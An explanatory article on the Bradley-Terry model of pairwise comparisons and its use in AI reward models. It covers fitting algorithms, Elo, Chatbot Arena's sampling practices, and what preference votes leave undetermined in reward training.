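# The Bradley-Terry model as a reward model: what intransitive and differing votes do to preference scores for AI answers

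## Pairwise votes, the Bradley-Terry model and reward models

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that turns votes between pairs of items into a score for each item. The difference between two items' scores gives the probability that a voter will prefer one to the other. In *Paired Comparisons*, Ralph Bradley named food technology, marketing research and sports as the fields that had used such comparisons most. Chatbot developers now use them too. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns from their votes to score answers, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers that score highly.

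In a pairwise vote, someone might ask a chatbot to explain opportunity cost, read two answers and pick the better one. The data include the prompt, both answers and the choice, but usually not how much better the winner seemed or why. Developers ask for choices instead of marks out of ten because, as Rawat (2026) argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can say which of two paragraphs is better.

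### The formula and the product rule

Give each item i a positive number p_i, its strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Work on AI mostly uses the logarithm of the strength, s_i = log p_i, which can take any value, positive or negative. This logarithm is the score, and in terms of scores the same formula reads

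P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a win probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction. Elo chess ratings follow the same curve in different units, with one unit of score equal to about 174 Elo points.

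The model has a simple consequence for odds, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The odds that i beats j equal p_i / p_j, and their logarithm equals s_i − s_j. Odds therefore multiply along a chain:

odds(i over k) = odds(i over j) × odds(j over k).

Under the product rule, if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 (75%) and B beats C at 2 to 1 (67%), then A must beat C at 6 to 1 (86%), even if nobody ever compared A with C. This makes the model useful when most pairs have no votes, but it is also a strong assumption about how people vote. The rule and the model each imply the other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a derivation published by I. J. Good in 1955, which reaches the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each item a single strength and requiring odds to multiply.

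Jech's 1983 argument about sports tournaments shows the rule's appeal. Suppose i and k never meet, and the only evidence is their results against j. Jech counts a win for i over k when i beats j and j beats k, counts a win for k over i when both matches go the other way, and ignores mixed results. The ratio of the probabilities of these two outcomes equals the odds that i beats j multiplied by the odds that j beats k. Jech called this the "one and only one correct way" to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold. Jech assumes that results against j carry over to a match between i and k, but votes on answers need not follow that pattern. Most voters may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, because scores lie on a line.

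### Where the model came from, and two readings of its noise

Several people arrived at the model, or something close to it, in different ways. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the formula itself to rate chess players, in a 1929 paper (some accounts say 1928). Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Some authors therefore call it the "Bradley-Terry-Luce" model.

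Thurstone's account explains why votes are noisy. An observer's reaction to each item varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer picks whichever item produces the stronger reaction at the time. Thurstone wrote that if one specimen of handwriting seems better than another, the two reactions differ "at least on this occasion". In Thurstone's own model, the variation in reactions follows a bell curve. If it instead follows the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many small random influences, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

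On this reading, a win probability of 73% describes a voter who errs at random. Someone who compared the same two answers a hundred times would pick A about 73 times and B, by mistake, about 27 times. Thurstone had this case in mind when he wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law of comparative judgment applies ideally to a single observer who makes several hundred judgments of every pair.

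Votes on chatbot answers rarely look like that. They come from many people, and a given pair of answers typically gets only a few votes. So 73% may instead describe a divided population, in which 73 people in a hundred always prefer A, the other 27 always prefer B, and nobody has made a mistake. The count for this pair is the same under both readings. If voters' judgment is unsteady, the score estimates a quality they would all agree on if it were steadier, whereas if the population is divided, the score summarises the mix of preferences, and the 27 votes reflect what a minority wants.

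The two readings also give different reasons for trusting the product rule. Suppose 73% of voters rank answer A above B above C, and the other 27% rank them in reverse. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with 73% of the vote, but the product rule requires 88% for A over C. A single voter with Thurstone's bell-curve errors would give 89%, so the choice of curve hardly matters. A divided population can satisfy the rule, for instance when people's tastes for each answer vary independently and follow the Gumbel distribution, but disagreement alone gives no reason to expect it.

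### From leaderboards to reward models

AI developers fit the Bradley-Terry model to votes in two different settings. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard treats each language model as a player and each vote as a match, and gives each language model one score, which averages over the prompts visitors happened to send. There are few players, and each plays a great many matches.

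A reward model is a neural network r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, the reward, as the answer's score. The item being scored is the answer together with its prompt, so the same sentence can earn a high reward after one question and a low one after another. A leaderboard can estimate each player's score from that player's own matches, but any text can be an answer, and almost none of the answers a reward model will have to score have ever appeared in a vote. The model therefore has to generalise from the answers that people have compared.

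The usual construction, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then train the whole on votes. Write y+ for the answer that the voter preferred and y− for the one that the voter rejected. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this vote a probability of σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), and training makes the recorded votes as probable as possible by minimising the average of

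loss = −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)).

When both answers receive the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it is behind by 2, so the loss is largest for confident errors. Minimizing the loss also fits the gap between two rewards to the share of votes each answer gets. If a hundred people vote on one pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by about 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that a voter chooses A.

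OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later work, on about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Because pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, the reward model overfit when they were mixed into the data as separate votes. OpenAI therefore kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged their losses.

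Some developers also ask labelers how much better the winner is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the loss, so that a clear win required a larger gap than a narrow one. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce graded judgments to a winner and a loser. The votes can also come from a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares answers against a list of written principles, and a preference model learns from those comparisons.

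### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, answers a new set of prompts, and the trained reward model scores the answers in place of the voters. An optimisation algorithm then changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable, while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this stage. Developers also use reward models more simply, by generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward, either to show to a user or to use as training data.

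Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, fits the same Bradley-Terry likelihood to the same kind of votes without a separate reward model. It replaces r(x, y) with τ · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting policy and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The score therefore comes from the policy's own probabilities.

Preference votes are no longer the only source of reward, because for some tasks a program can check the answer. A model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Code can be checked with a set of tests, and a formal proof with a proof checker. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it usually needs no reward model. In his book, dated 11 September 2026, Lambert writes that the main innovation in post-training is in this method and in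 reasoning training, and he describes RLHF as "just one piece" of the process.

Preference training remains a substantial part of the process, because no program can check whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear or whether a reply to an anxious person strikes the right tone. Lambert writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, used verifiable rewards on reasoning problems and preference-trained reward models for general requests. It is hard to say how the leading companies divide training between the two kinds of reward today, since they have not published their full recipes.

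### Three assumptions

A reward model of this kind assumes that a single score per answer can cover accuracy, brevity, tone and safety. *CSPF* (2026), a paper on evaluating answers that no program can verify, objects that such a score hides the trade-offs behind each judgment, so a gain in overall preference can mask a decline in one quality.

The model also assumes one kind of voter. The loss has no term for who cast a vote, so votes from labelers with opposite tastes count the same. Rawat argues that if labelers differ systematically, pooling their votes does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score then reflects a particular way of combining votes, which depends on the loss and on who voted on which pairs, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

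The last assumption is that voters have made enough comparisons of the right kinds. Votes determine differences in reward only within the range of answers that people compared. Outside that range, the reward depends on how the network generalises. Training the policy then shifts it towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that no voter saw.

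## Fitting scores to a table of votes

Suppose ten people vote on each pair of three answers. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 8–2. No set of scores reproduces all three results, because under the product rule, 70% for A over B and 70% for B over C imply 84% for A over C, but A won only 80% of those votes. With so few votes, chance could easily produce this gap. The usual way to choose scores is maximum likelihood, which means taking the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

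### The likelihood and the wins-match condition

Write w_ij for the number of votes that preferred item i to item j, and n_ij = w_ij + w_ji for all the votes on that pair. If the votes are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, which gives the log-likelihood

ℓ(s) = Σ w_ij log σ(s_i − s_j),

where the sum runs over every pair in both directions. The loss for training a reward model is this same quantity with its sign reversed, averaged over votes.

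The log-likelihood is concave, so an algorithm that keeps increasing it cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Each term has the form log σ(z), where z is the difference between two scores. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which falls as z grows, so each term is concave in the scores, and a sum of concave functions is concave.

At the top the slope is zero in every direction. Raising s_i by a small amount changes the log-likelihood at the rate

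Σ_j w_ij − Σ_j n_ij σ(s_i − s_j).

The first sum is the number of votes that item i won, and the second is the number the model predicts it would win. The rate is zero at the best fit, so every item's predicted number of wins equals its observed number (the wins-match condition).

In the example, A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. A's record mirrors C's, so we can put B at 0, A at x and C at −x. A's condition becomes 10σ(x) + 10σ(2x) = 15, which gives x ≈ 0.756.

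| Pair | Votes | Observed share | Gap in fitted scores | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7–3 | 70% | 0.756 | 68% |
| B over C | 7–3 | 70% | 0.756 | 68% |
| A over C | 8–2 | 80% | 1.513 | 82% |

The fitted model's prediction for each pair is slightly off, but its predicted win totals are exactly right. For example, A's predicted wins are 6.8 + 8.2 = 15. When the number of votes on each pair is fixed, the scores depend only on these totals. If A had beaten B 8–2, B had beaten C 8–2 and A had beaten C 7–3, the totals would still be 15, 10 and 5, and the scores would be the same.

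With only thirty votes, the scores are also very uncertain. By the standard large-sample approximation, the 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from about −0.4 to 1.9. This includes zero, so we can't tell from these votes which of the two is better.

Some voters declare a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arena's published method counted a tie as half a win for each side, so the condition above can be used unchanged. Other versions of the model predict ties explicitly. When Ameli and colleagues fitted two classic versions of this kind to Arena's votes, the error on ties exceeded 10%, because one parameter for the overall frequency of ties could not describe every pair. Letting that frequency vary between pairs cut the error by a factor of about 100.

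Since the model uses only the gaps between scores, votes can determine only those gaps. To get a single set of scores, statisticians add a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero. Newman (2022) uses that convention in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* and points out that it makes the strength p_i the odds that item i beats an average item, one with a score of 0.

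### Zermelo's algorithm

With more than a few items, nobody can solve the wins-match conditions by hand. Zermelo's 1929 paper contains a simple method that is still in use. Written in strengths, with W_i for item i's total wins, the condition rearranges to

p_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (p_i + p_j)].

The right-hand side still contains p_i, so this is not yet a solution. Zermelo's algorithm puts the current guesses into the right-hand side to calculate new ones, then repeats.

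Start the example with every strength at 1. For A the denominator is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, so its new strength is 15/10 = 1.5. B gets 10/10 = 1 and C gets 5/10 = 0.5. In the next round A's denominator is 10/(1.5 + 1) + 10/(1.5 + 0.5) = 9, so its strength rises to 1.67. It rises because the first round's strengths still predict too few wins for A: 10 × 1.5/2.5 + 10 × 1.5/2 = 13.5, against the 15 it actually won. Taking logarithms and shifting them to sum to zero gives these scores:

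| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.07 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.04 | −0.74 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.01 | −0.75 |
| Limit | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 |

The method is also a minorization-maximization algorithm, which explains why it never makes the fit worse. When the log-likelihood is written in terms of strengths, the terms −log(p_i + p_j) tie the items together and make it harder to maximize. The algorithm replaces each of these terms with its tangent line at the current guess. The tangent touches the curve at the guess and never lies above it, so any step that raises the simplified function raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. The simplified function also splits into a separate problem for each item, and solving each one gives exactly Zermelo's update.

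It can be slow. Newman groups the terms of the same condition differently and gets

p_i = Σ_j [w_ij p_j / (p_i + p_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (p_i + p_j)].

Zermelo's and Newman's algorithms reach the same scores, but on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's took about 1,270 rounds on average to converge and Newman's took 12. The advantage was smaller on real data, falling to about threefold on a season of American football. Newman updated the items one at a time, using each new strength immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) proved in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that one-at-a-time updates always converge from a starting point near the solution, whereas updating all the items at once can fail to converge.

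### When the scores run away

Now suppose A wins all 20 of its votes. The wins-match condition requires the model to predict 20 wins for A, so A's win probability must be exactly 100% against both B and C. No finite score gives that probability. If A's score is 3 above B's, the probability of A's ten straight wins over B is 62%. With a gap of 5 it is 94%, and with a gap of 10 it is 99.95%. A larger gap always fits the votes better, so A's score grows for as long as the algorithm runs.

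In 1957 L. R. Ford proved that a finite best fit exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. No finite best fit exists, then, if an item or a whole group never loses to the rest. A one-sided result on a single pair doesn't necessarily prevent a finite fit. If A had beaten C 10–0 in the original example, the condition would still hold, because C has beaten B and B has beaten A.

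The condition can also fail because nobody compared the two groups. In that case the scores don't diverge, but all the scores in one group can shift up or down relative to the other without changing the fit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two problems in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A chain of comparisons linking all the items is enough to make score differences identifiable, but whether the estimates are finite depends on the outcomes.

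A penalty on large scores fixes both failures. The common ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of Σ s_i² from the log-likelihood, so beyond some point, raising a score increases the penalty more than it improves the fit. Newman uses a penalty equivalent to giving each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item. If A wins all 20 of its votes and B still beats C 7–3, this penalty gives scores of about 2.31 for A, −0.54 for B and −1.26 for C. A's predicted probability of beating B is about 95%.

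That 95% depends as much on the penalty as on the votes. The votes put A well ahead, but a weaker penalty would put it further ahead. If nobody has compared members of one group with members of another, the penalty alone determines how the two groups rank against each other. Ridge, for instance, gives both groups an average score of zero. The software then prints a complete ranking without marking which comparisons have no votes behind them. This problem is extreme for reward models, because people compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt.

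### Elo and the order of the votes

The Elo system, best known from chess, uses the same win-probability curve but never looks at the whole table. After each vote it moves the winner up and the loser down by

K × (1 − the win probability that the current scores gave the winner),

where K sets the step size. An expected win barely changes the scores and an upset changes them a lot. Fang and colleagues note that one can read this update as a single uphill step on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, taken with one vote at a time.

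Elo updates the current scores after each vote, so the order of the votes matters. Suppose A and B start with equal scores, K is 32 points, and A wins seven of ten votes. If A wins the first seven and loses the last three, Elo puts A 43 points ahead. If the three losses come first, A finishes 127 points ahead. Maximum likelihood puts A 147 points ahead in both cases because it uses only the vote totals. A smaller K makes the order matter less, but it also makes the scores move more slowly from their starting values.

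Counting recent games more heavily makes sense for chess players, because they improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change between votes, so the order of the votes carries no information about its quality. Chatbot Arena began with Elo and later switched to a Bradley-Terry fit.

### Uneven sampling and removed models on Chatbot Arena

Even after the switch, Arena's scores still depend on some choices about how to collect votes. Its software decides which language models are compared, how often, and when a language model stops appearing. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, comparing some language models more often than others would make some scores less certain but would not systematically raise or lower them. It can do so when win probabilities depend on something Bradley-Terry leaves out, such as the kind of prompt.

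Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Arena's practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million battles and 243 public language models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. No model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

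Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had cut the sampling rate of 205 of the 243 models to nearly zero without announcing it. Arena's official list of retired models named 47. The cuts affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open-weight models.

Two simulations show how removing models could distort the ranking. In one, four models were compared in 2,000 battles while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D left halfway through, its early losses stayed in the data, but it missed the later battles, which would have favoured it. A and D ranked lower than when D stayed, while B and C ranked higher. In the other, seven models with known skills were compared in either many different pairings or only a few. The fit recovered the correct order from many pairings but misplaced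 four of the seven models when there were few.

Singh and colleagues chose the win probabilities and pairings by hand, so their simulations show that the distortion is possible but not how large it was on Arena. Arena's prompts did change. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues also warned that removing models could break Arena's comparisons into separate groups, but they did not show that this had happened.

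Singh and colleagues' most disputed finding concerns private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Every fitted score is partly luck, so the highest of several tends to be too high, even if each is accurate on average. The size of this effect is less clear. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions but about 50 from 20. Arena objected that both figures depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive.

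In a real test, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty on each score was about 20 points, so a gap of this size is expected from chance. This supports Arena's claim that the fit was working properly, but it also means a company could gain several places by publishing the luckier of two results.

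Arena has since changed several of these practices. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, published when the site was called LMArena, Arena has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the fit has given less weight to frequently occurring battles since July 2025. This offsets uneven sampling but widens the confidence intervals, so more models tie. Since September 2025, a model that Arena tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough votes after its release. In May 2026, Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct two biases in a new source of votes, including a tendency to favour the answer on the left.

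The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, still lets every company test multiple versions privately. Publicly available models typically have equal chances of appearing, though Arena may show new or leading ones more often. Arena maintains that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. That can be true only for battles that take place, because reweighting can't supply votes on today's prompts for a model that left a year ago. Arena also keeps retired models' old battles in the fit, since they contain information about the models that remain. In the simulation with changing prompts, old battles like these caused the shift in the ranking.

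## What comparison data leave undetermined in a reward model

Votes leave more undetermined in a reward model than on a leaderboard. Some properties of the reward would remain undetermined even with unlimited votes between answers to the same prompt. Others could be determined with enough votes, but with realistic numbers they depend heavily on the network and how developers train it.

### Rewards for different prompts have no common zero

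Suppose a reward model gives rewards of 2 and 1 to two explanations of opportunity cost, and −3 and −5 to two replies to an anxious person. It predicts that 73% of voters will prefer the first explanation and 88% will prefer the first reply. Adding 10 to the rewards of both replies makes them 7 and 5, but the gap is still 2, so every prediction stays the same.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any function C(x) of the prompt to the reward r(x, y) changes no predicted vote, because C(x) cancels when both answers belong to the same prompt. The network's offset for each prompt comes instead from its starting weights and the side effects of training. If the network happened to give high rewards to every answer about cooking, votes between answers to the same prompt would not correct it.

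Whether this matters depends on how developers use the reward:

| Use of the reward | Effect of changing the offsets |
|---|---|
| Ranking answers to one prompt, or picking the best | None |
| Finding the best policy under a KL penalty | None |
| Comparing two policies' average rewards on the same prompts | None |
| Applying one threshold to answers from all prompts | Changes which answers pass |
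| Comparing average rewards on different sets of prompts | Can reverse the result |
| Applying a non-linear function to the reward before training | Changes the trained policy |

Adding a prompt-dependent offset C(x) to the reward does not change the best policy under a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this from the formula for that policy, which gives answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). The offset multiplies this weight by exp(C(x)/τ) for every answer to the prompt, and the common factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The offset can still make training less stable because it adds variance to the estimated gradients. Developers have reduced this variance by subtracting a baseline, such as the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt.

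Wang and colleagues also subtract a reference reward. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they estimate the 85th percentile of the rewards for each prompt's sampled answers. A positive reward then means the model predicts that most voters would prefer the answer to the reference. This makes a single threshold meaningful, but only relative to the reference, so an answer can pass because the reference for its prompt was poor.

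### How a network connects isolated pairs

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with Arena, which at an earlier stage had 1.7 million votes on 130 language models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in one vote, so N answers come with N/2 votes. But estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes a number of votes that grows at least as fast as N log N.

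If each answer had its own free score, the fit would fail. The two answers in each pair would be compared only with each other, in a single vote. The winner would be undefeated, so by Ford's condition the gap between their scores would grow without limit. Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT compare more answers with each other, but each ranking still has an undefeated answer at the top.

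A reward model avoids this by computing every reward from the same parameters, so a vote on one pair also changes the rewards of other answers. Statisticians have used this idea since at least 1973, when Springall modelled an item's score as a weighted sum of its measured features. If the features of an answer were its length and its number of factual errors, the fit would have only two weights to estimate, and a few thousand isolated pairs could be plenty. A feature of the prompt alone would be the same for both answers in a pair, so the votes could not determine its weight.

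Sun and colleagues prove a convergence result for neural networks that take as input an embedding, a list of numbers representing a prompt and its answer. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of votes grows, a suitable network that comes close to minimising the loss recovers the true win probabilities, and with them the reward gaps over most of the embedding space. They describe this as recovering the true reward up to an additive constant. When every vote compares answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant.

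This justifies the method in principle, but the error bound is of little use for realistic datasets. Ignoring logarithmic terms, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of votes, s measures smoothness and d is the dimension of the embedding. With s = 10 and d = 1,000, halving the bound would take about 2^101 times as many votes. Reward models clearly learn faster than that, presumably because the reward depends on far fewer than 1,000 directions in the embedding, but the theorem doesn't show this.

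### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't have to predict vote shares accurately, as long as it puts answers in the right order. The right order is enough when developers generate several answers and keep the best, but not when they train with a KL penalty, because the difference between two answers' scores then determines how strongly the policy shifts towards the better one.

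One alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier. It splits each vote into two examples, one answer that won and one that lost, and learns to predict from a single answer whether it won. The log-odds of winning then serve as the reward. The classifier estimates how often an answer beats a typical other answer, without considering which one it was compared with in the vote. Developers can use any standard classifier, including those based on decision trees.

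Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. Six language models generated answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model supplied the votes, with added noise that made mistakes more likely when its scores for two answers were close. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the existing reward model scored that answer.

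The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and they kept their lead as the number of votes rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Across error rates from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of votes were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors became more common. The simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry curve exactly, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how the methods handle limited, noisy data rather than from a wrong assumption about voters. The networks were small and used fixed embeddings, so the results might differ when developers retrain a whole language model.

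Sun and colleagues also trained reward models on votes between answers to different prompts, and these models were better than those trained on the usual votes within a prompt. The benefit was greater when the answers to a prompt differed less. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, votes within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and votes across prompts helped a great deal. Most of this advantage disappeared when they paired the best answer with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

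In principle, votes between answers to different prompts could also determine the offsets. But it is unclear what a person would mean by preferring an explanation of opportunity cost to a reply to an anxious person. This problem doesn't arise in the experiment, because the simulated voter is a model that compares two of its own scores. If that model learned from votes between answers to the same prompt, its offsets were arbitrary too. The best-of-500 test wouldn't reveal this, since it only compares answers to the same prompt.

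### Small gaps and inattentive voters

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the longer version of the study, includes a calculation that helps explain why varied answers are useful. Suppose voters choose the better of two answers with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the answers' true rewards and a larger β means less noise. Suppose also that the true rewards of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve. When β times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, voters pick the better answer in 67.5% of random pairs. When it is 2, they do so in 78%. Doubling the standard deviation therefore gives the same improvement as doubling β.

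Votes determine only the product of β and the reward gap between two answers. A win probability of 73% fits a gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of 10 with β = 0.1 equally well. The usual loss sets β to 1, so rewards are in units of the voters' noise.

If β is the same for every pair, getting it wrong does little harm, because the error stretches or shrinks all the reward gaps by one factor and a different KL penalty τ can make up for it. The problem is more serious when β varies because some differences are easier to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". Voters may split evenly between two explanations because both are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few of them spot. The reward model learns a gap near zero in both cases, so training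 does little to steer the policy away from the error.

More votes of the same kind can't separate the two cases. Xing proves that if attention can vary from pair to pair, any set of rewards that agrees with every majority can reproduce the vote shares exactly. If voters can also have biases, such as a taste for familiar formats, any set of rewards can do so. Even when a voter's level of attention is known, low attention increases the number of votes needed. By Xing's lower bound, finding the better of two answers with an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 3 votes when β times the gap is 1, and at least 257 when it is 0.1.

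People can differ greatly in β. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The participants' estimated β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a gap of one step, a participant with the lowest β would choose correctly about 61% of the time, and one with the highest about 94% of the time.

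Response times contained some of the missing information. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while a response time carried 0.035 bits. Xing suggests that companies collecting votes should release the response times they typically already record. These might help distinguish a narrow preference from a strong one, but they are less likely to help with hidden errors, because a voter who never notices an error has no reason to respond differently. The experiment also used angles, which are much simpler to judge than answers.

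### Near-certain votes

At the other extreme, voters all agree on a pair, as they must when it has only one vote. Votes on other pairs help limit how far training widens the gap between the two answers' rewards, because they affect the same parameters. Developers also stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum, so the size of the gap depends partly on when they stop.

Even with many votes on each pair, large gaps are hard to measure. An answer that beats the reference 99% of the time has a reward 4.6 above the reference's, and one that wins 99.9% of the time has a reward 6.9 above it. Wang and colleagues calculate that training on these raw rewards with τ = 1 multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10. Yet a person would see little difference between the two answers, and a reward model is unlikely to measure that difference reliably. Wang and colleagues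 instead train on log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference reward, which reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01.

Small errors in estimating near-certain votes can also cause large errors in predictions for other pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives essentially this example. Answers A and B both almost always beat a poor answer C, and nobody has compared A with B. If B beats C 98% of the time and A beats C 98.01% of the time, the product rule predicts a nearly even vote between A and B. If A instead beats C 99.99% of the time, it predicts that A will beat B 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The two rates for A against C differ by only about two votes in a hundred.

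Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity affects any model in which the win probability is a smooth, symmetric, increasing function of the score gap, so replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's bell curve wouldn't remove it. The practical remedy is to compare A with B directly. A few dozen such votes would be better evidence of which is better than hundreds of votes on comparisons with C.

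### Choosing which answers to compare

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses two quantities to explain why a reward model learns more from some sets of comparisons than from others. The first is the margin, the gap in true reward between two answers that the model will have to rank. The model ranks them correctly if the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, so larger margins allow larger errors.

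The second is connectivity. Take two candidate reward functions, f and g, and write Δf for the gap that f gives a pair of answers. The connectivity λ is the smallest possible value, over all choices of f and g, of

(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g among answers to the same prompt).

The numerator uses the comparison distribution, while the denominator uses the answers the model will later score. When λ is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on every pair that people compared and still disagree about those later answers. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores makes no difference, because the variance is taken within each prompt. If each answer had its own free score, λ would equal the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, which is zero when the graph is in separate pieces. A neural network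 can have a positive λ even when the compared pairs are isolated from one another, because its shared parameters limit which functions it can represent.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy. For any k > 0,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² λ).

Here D is a constant, and the complexity term depends on the network and falls as votes accumulate. Halving the connectivity doubles the penalty, and halving the margin k quadruples it. The bound assumes that some reward function matches the true win probabilities. When none does, the fit approaches the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the votes.

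In simulated votes over 16 items, spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, especially when votes were few. Connectivity fell when the losing items were chosen to be nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it could also be poor when connectivity was high. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

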